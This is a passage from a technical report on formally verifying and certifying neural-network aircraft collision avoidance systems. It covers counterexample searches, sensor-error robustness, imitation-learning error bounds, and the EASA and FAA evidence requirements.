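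Some of these are serious, such as a large area in which the network advises clear of conflict although a collision is only seconds away. Many others occur where the safeable regions of a climb and a descent meet at a single point, as the two safe regions do at 5.55 seconds in the table above. The network would have to switch between the two advisories at exactly that point, but a trained network is an approximation and will almost never do so. If it advises a descent when the intruder is 5 ft below, the aircraft are 95 ft apart when they lose horizontal separation, which only just counts as an NMAC.

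The straight-line approximation does not cause the counterexamples. In a separate series of 143,048 queries, their number stayed near 16,600 whether the lines enlarged or shrank the forbidden regions.

As a remedy, Julian and colleagues propose checking only states where at least two advisories are safeable, which gives the network room to place its boundary. They left the consequences for future work. With this relaxed check, the induction argument guarantees safety only if each permitted advisory leads to another state with at least two safeable advisories. Otherwise, the aircraft can enter the narrow strip of states that the check leaves out.

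### Requirements from a proved control envelope

Teuber and colleagues start from a control envelope, a rule that permits one or more actions in each state and comes with a proof that any sequence of permitted actions is safe. The proof is in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. Their method, VerSAILLE, extracts the invariant I and the list P(x) from the envelope and puts condition 2 into a form a verifier can check. Earlier work on ACAS X had already produced an envelope for vertical collision avoidance.

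The lists contain curved boundaries, such as the one produced by the squared speed in the cruise-control example, so ordinary verifiers cannot use them directly. A second method, Mosaic, replaces the curves with straight-line approximations and runs an ordinary verifier. It then tests each apparent counterexample against the original curves. This check is manageable because a ReLU network computes a single linear formula on each piece of its input space. The check was necessary because the approximation alone produced false counterexamples for one of the two networks that turned out to be safe.

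The check covered eight VerticalCAS networks, each for a different previous advisory. The intruder flew level, the ownship climbed or descended at up to 100 ft/s, and τ ranged from 6 to 40 seconds.

| Previous advisory | Result | Time | Regions with counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 h | – |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 h | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.45 h | 49,428 |
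| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.18 h | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.05 h | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.89 h | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.66 h | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.45 h | 7,846 |

In one counterexample, the ownship is following an advisory to climb when the network reverses it to a descent. A near mid-air collision (NMAC) occurs six seconds later, although a different advisory would have avoided it.

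"Safe" has a narrow meaning in this table. Like earlier work, the analysis leaves out the clear-of-conflict advisory, which led to most of the counterexamples that Julian and colleagues found. Even the two safe networks have counterexamples when the intruder also climbs or descends. The two proofs also do not cover a whole encounter, because once the do-not-climb network advises a descent at 1,500 ft/min, a network that failed the check makes the next decision. The induction works only if every network that the system can switch to satisfies condition 2.

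Mosaic lists every region in which a network breaks the rule. This list is more informative than an average error rate because a developer can use it to see where to retrain the network or use a fallback.

### What robustness and accuracy can contribute

Robustness can supply part of condition 2. If a verifier has proved that the advisory is constant throughout a box of states, the condition holds in the whole box provided that every state in it has that advisory on its list. Checking the lists requires a model of the aircraft's motion but no further analysis of the network. This step is derived here, but it is close to a published proposal by Păsăreanu and colleagues. They treat each region with a proved advisory as a contract that the network gives that advisory whenever the state lies in the region. A separate analysis then uses the contracts to prove that the rest of the system behaves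 safely. Outside the proved regions, a monitor must switch to a fail-safe action. They illustrate the full argument with an emergency braking system for cars but provide only the contracts for ACAS Xu.

Accuracy can also contribute, but only if the error is small in every state. Suppose each of the network's scores is within e of the table's score, and the advisory with the lowest score is chosen. The network's choice may then differ from the table's, but the table's score for it is at most 2e above the table's lowest score. To see why, let b be the table's best advisory and c the network's choice. The table's score for c is at most e above the network's score for c. The network's score for c is no higher than its score for b, which is at most e above the table's score for b. Condition 2 therefore holds if, throughout I, every advisory whose table score is within 2e of the lowest is on the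 list.

A shift in the decision boundary between two advisories is harmless wherever both are permitted. A low average error is not enough to ensure safety, because the error can still be very large in a few critical states.

Engineers have used the same idea for controllers with continuous outputs. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses a network to approximate a controller designed to tolerate errors up to a set limit. If the network's error stays below that limit at every state along the path, the controller's safety guarantee carries over to the network. The collision avoidance tables have no comparable guarantee, because they allow some NMACs.

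### Sensor error

So far we have assumed that the network receives the true state. *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024) gives a standard model of imperfect sensing, in which the network chooses its action from a measured state x̂ while the system evolves from the true state x. Suppose x̂ is always within δ of x.

Local robustness can extend a closed-loop proof for perfect sensing to a system with noisy sensors. If the advisory is constant within δ of the true state x, and the estimate x̂ lies within that distance, then N(x̂) = N(x) and the noisy system issues the same advisory as one with perfect sensors. The aircraft then move in the same way and reach the same next true state. If this holds at every decision, the two flights are identical and the proof applies to both. The proof also applies if the system averages scores over several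 possible states, provided that they all lie within δ of the true one. This is a derivation that needs only the definition of local robustness.

The advisory must be constant around every state on the path, but near a decision boundary it is not. Suppose the range error is at most 100 ft, so the band around a boundary is 200 ft wide. Aircraft closing at 1,200 ft/s cover 1,200 ft between decisions, six times the width of the band. If they cross the boundary straight on, about one crossing in six includes a decision inside the band, where the noise can change the advisory. Altitude errors are a further problem because they affect τ, which robustness tests usually hold fixed.

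A changed advisory does not have to be dangerous. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, prove a condition that allows for such changes. Without their additional terms for errors in the output, it is

N(x̂) ∈ P(x) for every state x in I and every measurement x̂ within δ of x.

The advisory chosen from the measured state must be on the list for the true state. It may differ from N(x), and several advisories may be possible within the error radius, as long as all of them are on that list. The key question is therefore where the network's behaviour changes under such errors.

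For a distant head-on intruder, both left and right turns may be permitted, so a boundary between them does no harm. Closer in, an ownship already turning right may no longer have time to reverse. The list then contains only right turns, and the network must not advise a left turn for any measurement within the error radius.

Even a correct envelope may leave no room for error. In an example from the 2025 paper, a robot moves towards a wall and may choose any forward speed that does not reach the wall before the next decision. This is safe with exact arithmetic, but at the wall the only permitted speed is zero, and the slightest error in speed causes a collision. Braking earlier does not help, because repeated small errors can still push the robot up to the wall. Allowing the robot to reverse makes the envelope robust. The paper also corrects a similar fault in the cruise-control envelope,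 which relied on the car braking at exactly its maximum rate.

They then rechecked the two safe VerticalCAS networks with small errors in the output, such as those from rounding. Both passed, and the checks took 27 and 19 minutes, compared with 19 and 16 minutes without errors. These checks cover rounding and imprecise execution but not sensor error, which they tested only on the robot. The condition above can therefore be checked for collision avoidance, but these networks have not yet passed it with noisy sensors.

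### Errors over a whole encounter

An average error rate needs a different argument because it permits some wrong advisories. Take the bound of 3 in a million from an error-free test on a million states, and an encounter with 60 decisions, one per second for a minute. If the bound applies at each decision, the probability of at least one wrong advisory is at most

60 × 0.000003 = 0.00018, or 1.8 in 10,000.

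This is the union bound, which does not require the errors to be independent. The total is not negligible compared with the table's own rate in simulation, about 1.5 NMACs per 10,000 encounters. However, most wrong advisories would not cause an NMAC.

The calculation assumes that the states at all 60 decisions come from the distribution used in the test. In flight, the network's advisories help determine which states occur. After one wrong turn, the aircraft may enter states that the table would never have led to, and the test gives no error rate for those. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed this problem for any system that learns to copy an expert. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result. If the copy errs with probability ε in the states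 that the expert visits, and each decision costs at most 1, then over T decisions

cost of the copy ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε.

The square arises because one error can lead to others. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal explanation in which the first error occurs at decision t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and, in the worst case, every later decision is also wrong. For 60 decisions and an ε of 3 in a million, this worst case gives an average of 0.0055 wrong advisories per encounter. The simple calculation gives 0.00018, about 30 times lower, and the general bound T²ε gives 0.0108.

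Part of the simple bound still holds if the test states come from encounters that the table steered. If the network and the table fly the same encounter, with the same start and the same disturbances, they pass through the same states until they first disagree. The probability that they ever disagree is therefore still at most 1.8 in 10,000. If they never disagree, the network's encounter ends in an NMAC only if the table's does. The network's NMAC rate is therefore at most the table's rate plus 1.8 in 10,000, or about 3.3 in 10,000. This derivation works because an NMAC counts only once per encounter, however many wrong advisories follow the first.

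The bound is of little use for the networks built so far, which disagree with the table far more often. At the 2% disagreement rate of Julian and colleagues' large network, the same sum is 60 × 0.02 = 1.2, which exceeds 1 and so places no limit on the probability. Such a network may leave the table's path in many encounters. A test on states from the table's flights then no longer represents the network's own flights, and neither does a test on random grid points.

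The developer can instead measure errors in the states that the network itself reaches. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost is then at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong advisory can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately after it. If a single wrong advisory raised the probability of an NMAC by at most 1 percentage point, the extra risk over 60 decisions would be at most 1.8 in a million. But in the last few seconds before a collision, one wrong advisory can decide the outcome, so u may be close to 1 and the bound returns to 1.8 in 10,000.

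Their training method, DAgger, collects such states in four steps:

1. Train a first network on the expert's decisions.
2. Let the network steer, and record the states it reaches.
3. Label each recorded state with the expert's decision and add it to the training data.
4. Train a new network on all the data, and repeat from step 2.

Collision avoidance suits this method unusually well because the expert is a table that can label any state in its domain with almost no computation. However, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that, in the worst case, access to an expert during training cannot improve on copying its recorded decisions.

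A small network may also be unable to copy the table everywhere, however much data it receives. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* that a learner with this limitation has to interact with its environment to discover which of its unavoidable mistakes are serious. For a collision avoidance network, that means flying simulated encounters to the end and counting a disagreement with the table as serious only if it brings the aircraft too close together.

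## What aviation guidance asks for and which evidence meets it

A company that wants to fly a collision avoidance network must convince a regulator that it is safe enough. In Europe the regulator is EASA, which published Issue 02 of its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* in 2024. The paper lists objectives for the applicant and describes the evidence EASA expects to accept. It covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and excludes networks that keep learning in service.

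The concept paper is not binding, but EASA is building its formal rules on it, according to the terms of reference in EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA does not specify tools or processes, so an applicant has to argue that a particular proof or test meets an objective.

### The objectives in Issue 02

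| Objective | What the applicant should do | What EASA adds |
|---|---|---|
| LM-02 | Set measures of stability and robustness, with acceptable levels | The applicant chooses the levels, but disturbances used to test stability should be representative of the operational design domain |
| LM-04 | Provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds" | Bounds may come from theory or from a large separate test set |
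| LM-10 | Check the trained network against its requirements | Test cases should cover every requirement |
| LM-12 | Verify the trained network's stability over the whole operational design domain | Cases should include sensor noise, singular points, edges and corners |
| LM-13 | Verify the trained network's robustness "in adverse conditions" | Cases should include inputs unlike the training data and adversarial inputs |
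| LM-14 | Verify the bounds from LM-04 with the test data | The applicant should record the evidence |
| SU-01 | Establish how accurate the reference model is | The imitation should be as accurate as the reference is credible, or the applicant should compensate for the difference |
| SU-02 | Identify, document and mitigate the extra uncertainty of using an imitation | Sharp jumps in the reference model may be hard to imitate |

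In addition to the other objectives, two SU objectives apply to surrogate models, which approximate the output of a more detailed model with fewer computing resources. EASA mainly has physics simulations in mind. A collision avoidance network loosely fits the definition, with the lookup table as the reference model, though it saves memory instead of computing time.

For LM-04, EASA gives this bound on the generalisation gap from Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) theory:

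gap < √((d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ))/n)

Here *d* is the VC dimension, *n* is the number of training states, and δ is the permitted probability that the bound fails. For one ACAS Xu prototype network, with 2,662,704 training states and the earlier rough estimate of 93,000 for *d*, the bound is 0.38 at 95% confidence, so the network could be wrong 38 percentage points more often in flight than in training. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks and suggests using a separate test set in the meantime.

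### Stability, robustness and local robustness

Local robustness, as researchers use the term, is closest to what EASA calls stability. Both concern small changes in the input, but they differ in three ways.

The first is the size of the change, δ. Researchers often choose δ for convenience, whereas EASA wants it to reflect operating conditions. If a sensor measures range to within 100 ft, the matching δ for the ACAS Xu prototype is 0.0016 of the permitted range. The smallest δ in the *Reluplex* tests was 0.01, or 608 ft. Those tests therefore allowed for larger changes at each state than the sensor error would cause, but they covered only five states.

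The second difference is coverage, since LM-12 applies to the whole operational design domain, specifically including singular points, where behaviour may change abruptly. One such point for the prototype is a bearing of ±180°, where Bak and Tran found that the advisory switched suddenly before a collision.

Finally, EASA requires the applicant to examine the effect of the noise and compare it with an acceptable level set in advance. The output does not have to stay constant, which matters because no network that gives more than one advisory can be locally robust everywhere. An applicant could, for example, accept a change of advisory if both advisories keep the aircraft apart.

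EASA's concept of robustness is broader and includes adverse conditions, such as snow and fog for a camera. For collision avoidance, the equivalents might be an intruder that turns harder than the designers assumed or a surveillance track that drops out for several seconds. A proof that the advisory is constant in a small box of inputs does not address either case.

In Objective LM-11, "stability" has another sense and applies to the learning algorithm. It refers to how much the result changes when the developer trains again with slightly different data or another random starting point.

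### What Proposed Issue 03 changes

EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 for a ten-week consultation that ended on 12 August 2026. The proposed issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. No final version had appeared by December 2026, when EASA's *More information on the concept paper consultation* still offered only the proposed one.

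EASA is developing the formal rules separately. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* describes the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which contains general guidance on trustworthy AI. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply that guidance to particular areas of aviation.

According to Christensen and colleagues, Proposed Issue 03 renumbers the objectives and splits LM-04 into S-LM-06, which covers a bound stated before training, and SU-LM-14, which covers a check of generalisation after training. The objectives on requirements, stability and robustness carry over.

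Under Issue 02, an applicant can take the bound for LM-04 from a test set and then verify it for LM-14 on the same test set, so the verification adds nothing. The split prevents this by requiring the applicant to state a bound before training.

It is less clear which bound would be useful before training. The VC formula needs only the architecture and the amount of data, but its bound of 0.38 is too loose to help. Hoeffding's inequality is another option, because its margin depends only on the number of test states and the confidence level. An applicant who plans to test on a million independent states can promise in advance, with 95% confidence, that the true error will exceed the test error by at most 0.0012. However, EASA measures the gap from the training error, so it might not accept this promise.

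### Evidence for each objective

Formal methods, including the verifiers described earlier, can support several of these objectives. In a 2023 project summarised in EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the agency and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace concluded that such methods can assess stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour. They demonstrated this on a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings for maintenance on the ground, a much less critical task than collision avoidance. They also found that the tools need to scale better. The project did not report that formal methods can provide generalisation bounds.

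Issue 02 is more cautious and says that formal methods for robustness appear "limited to local evaluations". This is no longer true of networks as small as the ACAS Xu prototype's, since a verifier has refuted property 7, which covers almost the whole input space of one network. Proving a property over the whole domain is still harder, as shown by the many boxes MathWorks left undecided.

**Requirements (LM-10).** The ten *Reluplex* properties would be a weak set of requirements, so meeting them would be weak evidence. Agreement with the table is a stronger requirement. The most useful requirement would be the list of permitted advisories from the induction argument, because it concerns single runs of the trained network but guarantees separation under the argument's assumptions. Only two of the eight VerticalCAS networks that Teuber and colleagues examined met it, under narrow conditions.

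**Stability (LM-12).** An applicant can show stability away from decision boundaries with proofs of local robustness, setting δ to the sensor's largest error. High robust shares such as those Irfan and colleagues report are not enough, because their boxes exclude the gaps that contain the decision boundaries, and EASA explicitly asks for edge cases. Near a boundary, the applicant could instead prove that every advisory sensor error can produce is permitted in the true state. Nobody has yet shown this for a collision avoidance network.

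**Robustness (LM-13).** Verifiers can supply the adversarial cases, and EASA suggests adding such cases to the training data. For inputs outside the trained ranges, the applicant has to show that the system detects them and responds safely. Simulation is the most practical way to test other adverse conditions. In Sheikhi and Bak's simulations, collisions increased at least fiftyfold when the intruder turned. An applicant with such a result would have to improve the system or exclude turning intruders from the operational design domain. Excluding them would make the system nearly useless in real traffic.

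**Generalisation (LM-04 and LM-14).** A test on separate data gives the tightest generalisation bound. EASA asks for test data that follow the right distribution and consist of independent samples, so a regular grid does not qualify. Simulated encounters from a realistic traffic model would qualify if each encounter counts as one sample. Current networks disagree with the table too often to pass such a test without errors, so an applicant would have to report a measured error rate plus a margin.

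**Accuracy of the table (SU-01).** The applicant needs the table's rate of near mid-air collisions (NMACs) in simulation, and the assumptions about pilots and intruders that the rate depends on, because evidence about the network alone cannot meet this objective.

**Uncertainty from imitation (SU-02).** EASA's warning about sharp jumps applies to the penalty that made the table's scores hard to imitate in 2018. Julian and colleagues applied the penalty by formula after running the network, which is a clear example of the mitigation EASA asks for. The applicant would also have to document the uncertainty introduced by rounding inputs to grid points.

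### Whether a safety net complies by construction

Christensen and colleagues argue that a safety net meets many of these objectives by construction. They single out LM-04, LM-10 and IMP-11, which covers the network after it is integrated into a larger system. They describe LM-12, LM-13 and LM-14 as by-products of the sweep that checks every grid point.

The claim is strongest for LM-10. If the requirement is that the network give the table's advisory at every grid point, the sweep fully proves that the network meets it.

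It also holds for LM-04 if the applicant measures errors against the nearest table entry, but not if the applicant uses an interpolated table or counts NMACs.

LM-14 raises a procedural problem because EASA wants test data for safety-related systems to share no points with the training data, whereas Christensen and colleagues use the whole table for both. EASA's exception for surrogate models only allows the test data to come entirely from the reference model. The applicant could reasonably reply that separate test data protect against failures on unseen inputs, and that a network which receives only grid points has none. EASA would have to accept that argument as a departure from its guidance.

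The safety net's construction does not guarantee that it meets LM-12. It gives the right advisory for the measured state, but sensor noise can move the measurement into another cell. Between 7,000 and 21,000 ft, the HorizontalCAS grid points are 2,000 ft apart. With a range error of up to 100 ft, a tenth of all ranges in that band are close enough to a cell edge for the measurement to cross it. If the table has different advisories on the two sides, the system can issue the wrong one for the true state.

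The sweep makes this problem easier to study because it records the advisory at every grid point. Each interior point has 26 neighbours, so a program could find every change of advisory between neighbours by comparing about 28 million pairs. The applicant would still have to decide which changes are harmless.

For LM-13, the sweep rules out adversarial grid points because the safety net has corrected every error on the grid. But the sweep doesn't cover inputs outside the grid. With rounding alone, an intruder at 70,000 ft would trigger the advisory for one at 56,000 ft. Perfect agreement with the table is also little evidence of how the system would handle an intruder much faster than the 200 ft/s that HorizontalCAS assumes.

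IMP-11 requires tests on the target hardware and with representative connections to other equipment, including the sensors. Christensen and colleagues ran their system on a workstation. Repeating the sweep on avionics hardware looks feasible. At the speeds they measured on an ordinary processor, evaluating every grid point would take 43 seconds for HorizontalCAS and 28 minutes for VerticalCAS. A processor a hundred times slower would need about 1.2 hours and two days, respectively. The repeated sweep would also show whether different arithmetic changes any advisory, a question EASA covers in IMP-06 and IMP-07, but the tests with sensors would still be needed.

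Christensen and colleagues expect the zero-error result to satisfy SU-LM-14, the check after training in Proposed Issue 03. They concede that theoretical bounds are too loose for S-LM-06 when networks are large, but VC theory gives no useful bound before training even for their own small networks. Each HorizontalCAS network has four layers of weights and 21,105 parameters, so its VC dimension is roughly 84,000 by the earlier estimate, which is more than the 53,792 grid points it learns from.

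### What remains for the whole system

None of the LM objectives directly requires that the aircraft stay apart. That requirement applies to the whole system, and under objective DA-10 EASA expects existing engineering standards to cover verification at that level.

Existing methods may not be enough, since Bak and Tran's backward search found whole types of collision that simulation missed. Reachability analysis could therefore strengthen the system-level evidence, but simulation is still needed for conditions its proofs don't cover.

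The system level also includes the code around the network, which averages the scores over possible states and combines the threats from several intruders.

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) also includes in-flight monitoring, because a generalisation guarantee applies only to inputs from the distribution identified during development. The monitor has to check groups of inputs as well as single ones, since a gradual change in traffic cannot be detected from one input.

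### The joint standard and the FAA

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a common standard for machine learning in aviation, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The draft opened for public comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). That month, the two bodies planned to publish the standard in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). In December 2026, the responsible working group's page (EUROCAE, *WG-114*) still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The accompanying document on use cases has been delayed by about a year, to June 2027.

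The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) instead works case by case and agrees on the evidence with each applicant in an "issue paper", according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer). An early example is a Collins Aerospace network that recommends cruising altitudes. Like the collision avoidance networks, it replaces a more demanding computation with a compact approximation, but its errors have much milder consequences. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US government report, names collision avoidance as a promising use and notes uncertainty about how to certify such systems.

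The FAA is also concerned that the joint standard focuses on the development process instead of the finished network. It wants applicants to set requirements for six characteristics and show that the deployed system meets them. The last column below lists evidence that could match each characteristic for a collision avoidance network.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
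| Precision | Agreement with the expected outputs in the data | Share of grid points with the table's advisory |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside and outside the operational design domain | Proved properties and tests beyond the trained ranges |
| Expected error | Statistical error in use | Separate test on simulated encounters |
| Level of confidence | Statistical assessment of how good the output is | Confidence level of that test |
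| Sensitivity | Change in output when the input changes | Bounds on the scores or proofs of local robustness |
| Data completeness | Coverage of all valid inputs | Comparison of the table's grid with the operational design domain |

Much of this evidence would also support EASA's objectives, so an applicant could use the same tests for both regulators. The six characteristics describe the network's outputs, so the FAA, like EASA, would need separate evidence about whole encounters.

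The more immediate obstacle is the required level of assurance. Aviation assurance levels run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where it would have minor effects. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially not accept machine learning at levels A and B, and that the first version of the joint standard will cover only C and D. Christensen and colleagues warn that a wrong collision avoidance advisory could have catastrophic consequences, which suggests level A or B. The level would depend on a safety assessment of the particular system, but a network at level A or B could not yet gain approval in Europe, even with evidence for every objective.
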